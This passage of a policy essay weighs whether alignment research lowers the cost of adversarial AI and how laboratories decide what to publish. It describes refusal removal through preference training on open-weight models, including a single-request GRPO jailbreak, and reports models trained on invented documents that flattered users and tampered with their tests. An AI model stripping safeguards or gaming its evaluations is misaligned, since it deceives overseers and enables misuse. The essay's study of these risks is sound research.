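Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure would show which training produced R1's censorship, which tests of the model did not establish. But they acknowledge that disclosure fails where the provider is out of reach or the state itself is the censor. For those cases they propose standard benchmarks of suppressed information and political bias that need no cooperation from the developer.

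Such benchmarks are feasible but easy to get wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by several models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, between GPT-5's 1.2 and GPT-4.1's 3.9. Only the breakdown by topic showed that DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals in China. Small tests are also unreliable. With eight questions per condition, Frank found that Kimi K2 censored Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than comparable Western ones, but with 32 questions the difference was 9 points.

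A test of slant also needs an agreed account of the facts. Ko proposes Taiwan's constitution as the reference for factual questions about its status, which Beijing would never accept. Just replacing "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and naming the People's Republic in full raised every model's score by 0.10 to 0.33 on a scale from −1 to +1. Matched requests like those of Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they compare a model's responses with each other and need no correct answer.

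Ball and Hackemann's other main remedy is competition, which lets users of a slanted model switch to another. (They also call for public education and more reflection by researchers.) Competition helps a dissatisfied Grok user but does little for someone in a country that blocks rival chatbots. It also works less well when rival developers train on the same slanted text, as the Nvidia result suggests. Open weights make competition more effective because a rival can correct an existing model instead of building its own. Perplexity could do this with R1 only because DeepSeek had published the weights.

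## Does alignment research make adversarial AI cheaper?

To retrain R1, Perplexity needed the model's parameters, which DeepSeek had published, and training methods that anyone can look up. People with worse intentions can use both, as some alignment researchers acknowledged early on. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method Anthropic developed for its chatbots, in which a model replaces many human labellers by judging answers against a list of written principles. They warned that methods for making models behave as their creators intend "also make it easier to train pernicious systems".

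It is hard to say how much easier alignment research makes it to build adversarial AI. The studies of the six cases measured what an attack needs or achieves, but not what it would have needed if there had been less alignment research.

### Counterfactual cost

An attack can be cheap without alignment research having made it cheap. The test is counterfactual cost, which is what an adversary would have had to spend if nobody had published a given piece of research. The research saves the adversary

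saving = C(without) − C(with)

where C(without) is the price of the cheapest route to a result without the research, and C(with) is the price of the cheapest route to the same result with it.

Suppose that supervised fine-tuning removes a model's refusals for 200 dollars, and a newly published preference method does so for 300. The new method saves an adversary nothing. If a developer then releases a model that resists supervised fine-tuning, the preference method may still work for 300 dollars when the cheapest alternative costs 2,000, which saves the adversary 1,700 dollars. Gemma 2 is the nearest real example, because ORPO, a preference method, removed its refusals much more thoroughly than supervised fine-tuning did.

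The saving from a published method also lasts only until another team would have published the same method. If that would have happened 18 months later, the original paper gave adversaries only an 18-month head start.

The answer also depends on how much alignment research the comparison leaves out. Without any, there would be no trained refusals to remove, but the models would also be much less useful. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that catastrophic misuse would then be extremely hard, because alignment techniques make a model's behaviour predictable and useful. The argument is about hypothetical systems that surpass people at nearly everything, but results from ordinary chatbots give it some support. Bai and colleagues gave models 64 adversarial prompts at successive points in training and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 4. A model trained with RLHF only to be helpful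 gave more harmful answers as training went on, while models also trained to be harmless gave less harmful ones.

Alignment training therefore makes a model more useful to an adversary but also harder to misuse. Safety removal undoes the safeguards and leaves the model useful. But *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that a safeguard can fail without having made misuse easier. Evidence that alignment research helps adversaries has to show that they are better off than they would have been without it.

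### What an adversary pays for

An adversary needs a model, data, a method, computing power, expertise and access.

The model is by far the most expensive item for anyone who has to build it. Training gpt-oss-120b used roughly $4.2 million of computing power, but an outsider can download the model for free. That saving comes from OpenAI's decision to release it.

The amount of data needed varies widely. Removing refusals took a few hundred examples, or a single request, while the reward model for persuasion needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A state can commission its own data. Ball and Hackemann report that the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models.

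A published method is free, but running it takes computing power and expertise. Reinforcement learning usually takes more computing power than imitation because the model has to write many answers to each prompt. Expertise is necessary because training runs fail in ways that papers rarely describe.

An attacker needs access to the part of the system that the attack changes. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, a jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts, RLHF requires at least a fine-tuning service, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. Publishing the model's parameters provides all three. Persuasion and censorship also require an audience, which no training method provides.

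Spending more on one item doesn't always make up for lacking another. A free method doesn't help someone who can't access the model's parameters. If a project costs 6,000 dollars in skilled labour, 1,500 in data and 500 in computing, a method that halves the computing bill saves only about 3 per cent of the total.

### The six cases compared

| Case | What was reused | From alignment research? | Simpler substitute | Who gains most | Strength of evidence |
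|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | DPO, ORPO, GRPO | DPO and ORPO yes, GRPO only partly | Supervised fine-tuning, on most models | Anyone with the parameters | Strong for small models |
| Raising dangerous capability | Reinforcement learning | Mostly not | A web browser and removed refusals gave most of the gain in biology | Well-funded adversaries | One thorough study of one model |
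| Recovering unlearned knowledge | Supervised fine-tuning | No | Already the simplest method | Anyone with the parameters | Strong for relearning, almost none for preference methods |
| Persuading people | Reward model, IPO | Yes | An instruction to use facts and evidence | Owners of popular chatbots | Good for the reward model, weak for IPO |
| Training attackers | GRPO and joint training | Partly | Human testers and untrained models, which usually do worse | Developers, and anyone who obtains the attacker | Good for attack success, none for who gains overall |
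| Enforcing an official line | Probably supervised fine-tuning or RLHF | Partly | Filtered training text, system prompts and output filters | States and developers | Strong for the behaviour, weak for the method behind it |

Preference methods clearly did something that simpler substitutes couldn't in only two cases, on Gemma 2 and in training attackers. Their advantage is less clear for persuasion. On the open-weight models, the reward model added 2.32 points. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence added 2.26 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive, and that takes one sentence in a prompt. The figures come from different sets of models, and an adversary could use both techniques, so the reward model may still be worth using.

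### General tools, public data and shared software

Alignment research may make adversarial AI cheaper in general, not just in individual attacks, because preference training can reinforce harmful behavior as well as safe behavior. Research that makes this training cheaper or more reliable therefore helps everyone who uses it, including adversaries the researchers never had in mind. DPO, for example, spared all of these users most of the engineering that RLHF required.

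Public data work in the same way. A safety comparison dataset pairs good answers with bad ones and labels which is which, so reversing its purpose takes no new labelling. For their main experiments on removing refusals, Zhang and colleagues took unsafe questions from earlier research and had ChatGPT generate the unsafe answers. Further experiments with an open-source dataset supported their findings. Puri and Prakash made their harmful reward model by retraining one that anybody could download.

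Shared software may have mattered most, because it replaces expertise. Paul Christiano, who later led the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models in 2018 and 2019, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the researchers had to build significant infrastructure to do so. Free software packages now provide much of that infrastructure. Companies that wanted better products are partly responsible for this change.

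Bai and colleagues' principles-based method lowers a different cost, that of labelling. This is a small expense for an outsider with a few hundred examples but a large one for anyone who wants to control what a chatbot says on thousands of subjects, so developers and states gain most from the method. Bai and colleagues thought its supervised stage might be especially accessible because it doesn't need an efficient reinforcement learning set-up.

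### Whether stronger safety training leaves more to reverse

Better alignment may make a model easier to corrupt, according to West and Aydin (2024) in *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They argue that a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad, and that the more cleanly training separates the two, the easier it may be to flip the model from one to the other without changing anything else. Their paper is an opinion article and contains no measurements.

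Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Emulated Disalignment* that stronger safety training in small models generally left more to reverse, except at the strongest setting they tried. No study seems to have repeated the test on current models, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some alignment research supports the premise that it makes adversarial AI cheaper. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that alignment training makes the parameters behind harmful answers easier to separate from those behind useful abilities. But this also helps defenders, who can remove the harmful parameters with little damage to useful abilities. The researchers measured separability by removing parameters in this way.

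*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models and two ways of removing refusals. Refusal rates fell by 74 and 62 per cent in ordinary chat models, but by only 29 and 45 per cent in reasoning models, which had refused less to begin with. The larger falls in chat models are not enough to confirm the paradox, because a model that refuses more has more refusals to lose. To confirm it, the models that initially refused more would have to end up worse than the others.

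Zhang and colleagues' ORPO results allow a rough check of this. Gemma 2 was by far the safest of the four models before the attack and Mistral the least safe, but afterwards they were almost level. Across all four models, safety before the attack hardly predicted safety afterwards. The models also became more alike in the kinds of harm they would help with. On this evidence, stronger safety training did not make the outcome of ORPO much better or worse.

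Other experiments suggest the same, or that alignment training offers some protection. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), harmful fine-tuning returned Qwen models to roughly their behaviour before alignment, and apparently no further. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-4o with a version that had not been trained to refuse. Both became misaligned to a similar degree after supervised fine-tuning on incorrect answers.

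Earlier safety training can make a model harder to turn harmful through reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a training environment in which two models without safety training learned to exploit users, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. In other environments, safety training had the opposite effect. The paradox may therefore hold for some attacks, but nothing yet shows that it holds in general.

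### Substitutes and the origin of GRPO

The simplest reason to doubt that alignment research makes adversarial AI much cheaper is that supervised fine-tuning is often enough. That method is older than RLHF and useful for almost everything. It removed refusals from most small models, and with a few dozen documents it restored knowledge that models had been trained to forget. Preference training sometimes added almost nothing. DPO was poor at removing refusals, and IPO had no detectable effect on persuasion.

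The methods are also close relatives, so withholding one would leave others that do much the same. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, show that supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and the older reinforcement learning algorithm used in RLHF all fit one pattern. Each changes the model's parameters in proportion to the average of

w(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction of change that most quickly makes answer y to prompt x more likely, and w(x, y) is a weight. (The full version works token by token.) In supervised fine-tuning, the weight is always 1 and the answers come from a fixed collection. In GRPO, the model generates its own answers, and the weight is negative for answers that score below the group's average.

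GRPO, the method that removed refusals with a single request, came from research on mathematics, not safety. Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek and two universities, wanted a model that was better at mathematics and took less memory to train. They trained it on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each, and its score on competition problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. People who wanted models that were better at mathematics had good reason to invent such a method even if they had no interest in alignment.

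GRPO draws on both general reinforcement learning and RLHF. It simplifies a general reinforcement learning algorithm, but Shao and colleagues kept the reward model and the reference-model penalty familiar from RLHF. Some later users have dropped both. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, and uses a variant that rewards only correct answers and has no penalty. The attack by Russinovich and colleagues was closer to RLHF because it used a model as judge and kept the penalty. GRPO would probably have been developed without RLHF, though perhaps later and in a somewhat different form.

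Downloadable parameters probably matter more than any of these methods. *Misalignment or misuse?* calls publishing them the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it removes most of the barriers a developer could put up. An outsider with an open-weight model would use another method if DPO were unavailable, but without the parameters they would be limited to prompts or a fine-tuning service that the provider can monitor.

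Safety research also makes adversaries' work harder. Training GPT-5.6 on attacks made it much harder to attack, and filtering dangerous text before pre-training slowed relearning. *Misalignment or misuse?* sees no comparably direct route from robustness research to misuse, since such research stabilizes a model's behaviour without choosing what the behaviour should be. That seems right for attackers who rely on prompts, but it overlooks the model's owner. A censor, for example, could use robustness research to build a chatbot that users can't talk out of the official line. Most of these defences also protect hosted models, so they do little to hinder a determined outsider who has the parameters.

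### Did RLHF speed up AI as a whole?

If an older argument is right, the six cases matter much less than RLHF's effect on the pace of AI development. The argument is that RLHF turned language models into a product people would pay for, which brought money into the field sooner. Every later model then arrived earlier, including the ones adversaries download.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that RLHF was not yet important to revenue and that imitation worked nearly as well. In his view, it became more certain that others would develop RLHF as it grew more important, and avoiding it would have hidden what models could do and led to a more abrupt jump later. He also argued that researchers needed a working version to study its failures and build more ambitious methods on it. In a footnote he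 added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

The essay appeared two months after ChatGPT's release. In the longest exchange in the comments, Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had had the same effect as about 10 billion dollars of extra investment in AI. He added that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to the chat format, easy access and stronger underlying models that the public hadn't yet noticed. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

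The gap between Habryka's and Christiano's estimates narrowed once they defined their terms. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his estimate RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks of the delay.

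Both sides looked for a natural experiment. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 with supervised training and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Other readers pointed out that the later version might also have had different training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had threatened and insulted users in early 2023. He took it as an example of what companies would have had without RLHF and called it "economically unviable", but he was relying on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

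Later events support Habryka's claim about commercial importance. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the end of its second month, according to a bank's analysis quoted in the same discussion, and preference training became a standard part of building a chatbot. These events don't show whether imitation would have been enough, because nobody offered the public two versions of the same model, one trained each way.

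The evidence supports Christiano more on whether others would have developed these methods anyway. DPO soon offered a simpler alternative. The reinforcement learning that now uses a growing share of computing power mostly rewards correct answers, which companies had commercial reasons to pursue. Still, how quickly companies copied ChatGPT doesn't show when they would have started without it.

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, an essay from May 2023, argues that although safety researchers may be outnumbered a thousand to one, Christiano worked on RLHF before people seeking profit did. The essay adds that a field's total size is misleading. A major machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that year's work.

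Another reader objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. He is right, and this applies to harms as much as to benefits. If RLHF was inevitable, the effect of his work on adversaries may be smaller, but it is not zero.

The estimates can be roughly converted into money by supposing that the price of building a model with some dangerous ability halves every year. Bringing the whole field forward by one week then makes that model about 1 per cent cheaper on any given date, and sixteen weeks makes it about 19 per cent cheaper. Defenders get the same discount but have less time to prepare. Even Habryka's upper estimate is no longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models, so a developer's decision about releasing weights can matter as much to an outsider as RLHF's entire effect on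 the pace of AI.

Christiano thought the strongest argument against his group's record was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. That argument has become stronger since, because better underlying models have made all six cases more serious.

### Which work lowers which costs

| Kind of alignment work | Adversary's costs it can lower | Adversary's costs it can raise |
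|---|---|---|
| Preference-training methods and software | Method, expertise | Access, when they train refusals into hosted models |
| Public comparisons and reward models | Data | Few directly, though they help others restore a model's safety |
| Feedback from models that follow written principles | Data, mainly for developers and states | Access, as above |
| Training for helpfulness | Model, by making the starting point more useful | None |
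| Automated red-teaming | Expertise, if the attacker or its code gets out | Expertise and computing, once developers retrain on the attacks |
| Tamper resistance, unlearning and filtering | Little | Data and computing, usually by modest amounts |

Alignment research probably saves an outsider with an open-weight model only a little work and expertise, because supervised fine-tuning is already cheap. It saves more when the model resists training by imitation, or when the outsider is training an attacker model. Developers and states may save more than outsiders, since they want fine control over what a model says on many subjects and can afford to use the methods fully. However, they can also filter the training text or write a system prompt, and no study has compared the costs of those alternatives with the cost of preference training.

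To measure the effect, researchers could give teams of similar skill the same model, goal and budget, allow only some of them to use preference methods and public comparisons, and record the money and hours each team spends. The goal could be harmless, such as undoing a trained refusal to discuss an invented subject. Each method would need equally careful tuning, which Zhang and colleagues did not attempt. Researchers would then report the least money and time needed to reach a fixed level of success.

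A survey of the altered models that people share online would also help, by showing how many were altered through preference training and how many through imitation or direct editing. If nearly all used the simpler methods, the saving from preference research would be small, even if laboratory results suggested otherwise. The dates on which separate groups arrived at the same method would indicate how long a saving lasts.

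A developer could test the 2024 result separately by giving copies of one current model different amounts of safety training, attacking them all with the same budget, and comparing how harmful each becomes. Outsiders can't easily do this because they rarely have access to a model at several stages of its safety training.

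## How laboratories should decide what to publish

A laboratory deciding whether to publish a result has to weigh how much effort it would save an adversary against how much it would help people trying to prevent harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for this comparison.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper on publishing AI research after a dispute over GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. The critics said that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show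 that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often hold for software but doubt that they apply to AI.

### Who gains from a publication

A publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other anyway. It also helps them less if it contains only a small part of what an attack requires and they lack the skill or equipment to supply the rest. Research on defences can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

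The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A new insight matters most to experts who narrowly missed it. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from a good description. Weights, the model's parameters, matter most to people who can't afford the training run.

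How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many people the publication would set to work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. They suspect that the benefit to defenders is often small, because the defender may be a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and would probably have found the result itself. Election regulators and small firms that adapt open-weight models are less likely to do so. They can use the knowledge, but may learn of an attack only because somebody published it.

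The framework conflicts on one point with counterfactual impact, which counts the help a paper gives adversaries only until another team would have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore that consideration and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five teams find the same attack within a year. Each can truthfully say that withholding its own paper would delay the attack's publication by a few months at most, so all five publish, although the delay might have been several years if they had all withheld their papers.

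Withholding a result works if laboratories can coordinate. If they can't, a team that withholds its result loses the defensive value of publishing and delays attackers by only a few months. A single paper is better judged by how much harm its publication would add, while Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for writing a rule that other laboratories might adopt.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. A laboratory could therefore conclude that a paper would help attackers more than defenders and still have good reason to publish it.

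### Why software is a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing a software flaw usually makes software safer, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. One reason is that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Another is that attackers would have had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

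The effect of publishing a flaw depends heavily on whether it can be repaired, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw once a month while few people know of it, and ten times a month once it is public. If nobody publishes the flaw and it goes unrepaired for three years, there are 36 attacks. If publication forces a repair within two months, there are 20. If the finder instead tells the vendor privately and the repair also takes two months, there are two. But if no repair can reach the copies in use, publication leads to 360 attacks over the three years instead of 36.

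Other fields are closer to that last case. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss nuclear engineering, where the blueprint of a centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but not a better shelter.

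Their main concern is that AI exploits social habits, which are hard to change. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice, and checking every call for synthetic speech would involve surveillance, cost money and produce false alarms.

Their question about how much effort it takes to distribute a fix is just as troublesome for open-weight models. A developer can publish a safer version, but earlier copies don't change, and an attacker can keep whichever version is easiest to alter. There may also be no effective fix to distribute, since none of the tamper-resistant safeguards that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood determined efforts to remove them through training.

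Hosted models are more like software than open-weight models are, because the provider can change them for everybody at once. Attack research on open-weight models can still help developers before they release their next model. A developer that learns how easily refusals can be removed can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text or decide not to publish the weights. Most of the defensive value of such research probably comes from these decisions about future models.

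### Between full release and silence

| Option | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Results without the recipe | Warns defenders and leaves attackers to work out the method | Outsiders can't check the result, and news that an attack works invites people to look for it |
| Delay | Gives defenders time to prepare | Achieves little if nobody prepares or no repair is possible |
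| Notice to affected developers | Lets them repair hosted models first | They may ignore it, and they can't repair downloaded copies |
| Sharing with vetted groups or government institutes | Preserves some outside checking | Somebody has to choose the members, and may leave out small teams |
| Withholding code | Stops people who can't rebuild it | Skilled attackers can rebuild it, and honest replication takes longer |
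| Withholding data | Keeps back a part that can be expensive to replace | Outsiders can't look for errors or use the data to build detectors |
| Withholding weights | The laboratory can change its mind later, which it can't do after release | Outsiders can study the model only on its owner's terms |

Microsoft privately told other AI providers about an earlier jailbreak it named Skeleton Key, which worked on several companies' models. It also added a filter to the models it manages on its own cloud service and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. All of these were hosted systems that their owners could change.

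Reporting a flaw privately works only if the recipient acts on the report. In 2026 an anonymous researcher published flaws in Windows before patches existed. The researcher claimed to have contacted Microsoft privately first and received no answer. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft has since patched most of the flaws, but that attackers heavily exploited some in the meantime. Microsoft removed the researcher's account on GitHub, its code-sharing site, for making weaponized code available. The Stack quotes the company, apparently about the same dispute, as saying it has "no intention to pursue action" against people who publish security research.

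When a vendor doesn't respond, the finder usually sets a deadline for publishing the fault. In the invented example, a finder who waits three months without result and then publishes allows 23 attacks, three before publication and 20 after it, which is still better than 36. This reasoning doesn't justify threatening to publish when the vendor can't repair the fault.

When general publication seems too risky, the main alternative is to share a finding with a vetted group. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that if an alignment finding would also speed up progress towards dangerous capabilities, researchers could sometimes share it only with people building safeguards for powerful systems. National AI safety institutes might be good intermediaries. By then, the British institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had both expressed some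 intention to take on such a role. But Guest and colleagues concede that restricted sharing makes a finding harder to scrutinize and build on, and will often be the wrong choice.

When laboratories withhold research, the loss of scrutiny can be serious. Outside testers showed that tamper-resistant safeguards were weaker than their inventors claimed, and they could do so only because they had access to the safeguards. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security, and that some companies may do it mostly to look responsible, which they call "safety-washing". A laboratory that published its defences but withheld the attacks that beat them would make both problems worse.

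Secrecy also favours large laboratories. They can afford to train their own attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and they have findings to exchange with each other. A university group or a small developer relies much more on what others publish. A rule against publishing can protect trade secrets as well as the public, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these was the reason for withholding a particular result.

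### Microsoft's single-request result

Microsoft's researchers reported that training a model on one request with GRPO can remove its refusals. They published a general description of the method and detailed scores for all fifteen models. An appendix contains the complete instructions for the model that judged the answers. Microsoft (2026) also quoted the request in its blog post. The team withheld its code but offered access to researchers with a legitimate purpose.

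Publishing the finding was right. Companies that adapt open-weight models needed the warning, and they can act on it by testing a model again after training it. Attackers mostly gained little, because other people had already posted versions of these models with the refusals edited out, which the Microsoft team used for comparison.

The two larger Ministral models were an exception. After editing, they scored less than 2 per cent on a test of school mathematics, whereas the versions altered with GRPO scored 80 and 36 per cent. For these models, the paper described a way to alter them that preserved more of their ability, which attackers may not have had before.

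An attacker can use the detailed scores to see which models keep most of their ability. But the scores were worth publishing, because without them outsiders couldn't have seen how much ability other models lost.

Publishing the judge's instructions in full is harder to defend. GRPO is a standard method with free software, so the reward, which those instructions help define, is the part most specific to this attack. By printing them, the team revealed some of what it withheld the code to protect. It could have described the instructions in general terms and offered the full text on the same conditions as the code. Publishing the request revealed less, because it is mild and many people could think of something similar, but the team could have made its point in the blog post without the exact words.

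Withholding the code probably stopped only the least skilled attackers. It cost honest researchers little, since they could ask for it.

In its account, Microsoft does not mention giving advance notice to the companies whose models it altered, which include OpenAI, Google and Meta. Notice might have helped those companies test models they were about to release, though it could not have repaired copies already downloaded and would have delayed publication briefly.

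Other researchers have since used the attack to test a defence. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which appeared six months after Microsoft's blog post, describes training a model to give decoy answers once somebody has removed its refusals. The decoys are detailed and look helpful but contain errors that make them useless. The researchers attacked a defended version of Qwen3 14B with Microsoft's method. This removed the refusals, but 63 to 65 per cent of the answers had a fatal flaw when the attack trained only an adapter, and 53 to 54 per cent when it trained every parameter, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for undefended models.

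The attack rewards answers for compliance and detail without checking whether they are correct, so the decoys scored well. In the full-parameter attack, the defended model earned a higher reward than the undefended one, even though more than half of its answers were worthless. This result is the best argument for having published the attack in some detail, because a defence is hard to evaluate against a vague description.

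Publishing the defence could weaken it, because attackers who know about the decoys have reason to distrust what the model tells them. An expert may be able to pick out the false answers, but a novice probably can't, so the defence should keep much of its value against novices. It can't help with models that people have already downloaded without it.

### The persuasion study

Hackenburg and colleagues published their findings, the full wording of the eight persuasion strategies, and their code. In the preprint they promised all replication materials, but in the *Science* version they limited these to aggregated data and analysis code, without the raw conversations. They had trained their reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI held the weights and the team had no copy to release.

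The study's main findings don't lead to a simple fix. Warning people that a chatbot that presents many facts is persuasive, and sometimes less accurate, doesn't help them identify which of its claims are false. Shevlane and Dafoe had this kind of social weakness in mind. But the study did give regulators a reason to worry less about personalization and more about how companies train and instruct their models.

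The findings also save some effort for attackers who want a persuasive chatbot, because these attackers now know to build a reward model instead of training by imitation. States and large companies could have discovered this themselves, so smaller campaigns with some technical skill gain the most.

Even so, publishing the findings seems right. If independent researchers had kept quiet, the owner of a popular chatbot could still have learned from its users how to persuade people, and the public would have known less about the risk.

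The analysis code and the wording of the strategies are easier to judge. The code lets others check the results and would do little to help someone use AI to persuade people. Anyone can tell a chatbot to use facts and evidence, so withholding that instruction would have protected nobody.

The conversations are different because an outsider would need something like them to train a similar reward model. The researchers withheld them for privacy, but security is another reason, and it would still apply if they could make the logs perfectly anonymous. Without the conversations, outsiders can't recheck the accuracy ratings claim by claim or study how to detect a persuasive chatbot from them. Giving vetted researchers access would make much of this work possible.

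Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a Research Assurance board at AISI approved the study. University ethics committees focus mainly on a study's participants. A board at a security institute is better placed to consider misuse, but the paper records only its approval, so other laboratories can't learn from the board's reasoning.

### Impact statements at conferences

Many leading AI conferences now ask authors to write a statement about the ethical and social consequences of their work. Ball and Hackemann criticize the 2026 instructions of the International Conference on Machine Learning, where their own paper appeared. Those instructions let authors use a standard sentence instead of a "substantial discussion" if their work has only the well-established implications of advancing machine learning. The instructions also encourage authors to consider particular risks, but Ball and Hackemann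 think the standard sentence makes it too easy to avoid the question.

An analysis of the broader impact statements written for the NeurIPS conference in 2020 found that most authors discussed societal impact superficially and wrote more about benefits than harms. In interviews published in 2023, researchers from several areas of computer science agreed that they ought to consider unintended consequences but said they rarely did, partly because their field rewards speed. Both studies predate ICML's 2026 instructions, so they show that the problem already existed but not whether ICML's wording makes it worse.

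The impact statement in the Microsoft paper is better than the standard sentence. In it, the team admits that people could misuse the research and explains that it is withholding its code for that reason. But authors usually write such statements after finishing the work, and often after putting the paper online. A conference could learn more by asking what the authors withheld, whom they told in advance and why, but the answers would change little unless it asked before the paper became public.

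Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports Ball and Hackemann's call for developers to disclose more about their training. A state or large developer that wants to censor a chatbot already has the expertise, so secrecy would hardly hinder it but would make the censorship harder for auditors and users to recognize.

### What laboratories say they will publish

Laboratories seem to have clearer public rules for software flaws and model weights than for research papers. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI first privately reports flaws it finds in other organizations' software, and it leaves the timetable for publication open. Thinking Machines' plan for staged access covers model weights. Neither covers a paper that describes a new way to alter a model.

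Commercial interests can shape a laboratory's rules for publishing papers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, partly to protect its lead over competitors. An embargo adopted for commercial reasons may also slow misuse, but it delays everyone else's safety work.

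Other practices are known only from individual cases. OpenAI kept GPT-Red internal but published its success rates. AISI submits at least some of its research to an assurance board. A laboratory can also control what outsiders publish about it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review, and a less cooperative company could have withheld approval to suppress criticism.

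### Published safety research as training data

Future models may also learn from published safety research, because developers collect much of the training text from the web. A model might learn how researchers test for deception and then pass the tests without being honest. It might also come to behave like the AI systems described in the research.

Some experimental evidence supports the second possibility. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but the trained models flattered users more and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests that scored them. Further standard training removed the most serious behaviour.

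Something similar has happened by accident. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that repeated details from a fictional scenario in the company's research on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to published transcripts of the experiments that had ended up in the training text. It says it largely corrected the problem before release.

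These cases don't show that an ordinary research paper does any harm. The experiment used a concentrated set of documents on one theme, and the accident involved a large number of transcripts, whereas a paper is a tiny part of a web-sized collection. The worry is better founded for bulk transcripts and test questions than for papers that discuss them. Keeping safety research out of training text also has a drawback, since a model that knows the subject can help researchers with it.

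Researchers can reduce most of the risk without secrecy. They can put a distinctive marker in a dataset so that developers can filter it out of their training data, and they can keep some test questions off the web. The marker works only if developers cooperate. A developer who wants a deceptive model will ignore it, but has more direct ways to make one.

### Questions for a laboratory

A laboratory could work through these questions in order, starting before the research does.

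1. **What could someone do with the result, and is the experiment necessary?** A harmless substitute may answer the same scientific question.
2. **Who could already do the same thing, and at what cost?** The comparison should be with the cheapest method available. If most likely attackers already have one that works as well, the laboratory has little reason to withhold the finding.
3. **Which defenders need the result, and what would they do with it?** If the laboratory can't name any, the defensive case for publishing details is weak.
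4. **Can a repair reach the systems in use?** For a hosted model, the laboratory should notify the provider and set a deadline. For downloaded weights, notice can only help with future versions.
5. **Which parts do those defenders need?** The laboratory should decide separately about the finding, the general method, the detailed instructions, the code, the data and the weights. It should also check that one part doesn't give away another.
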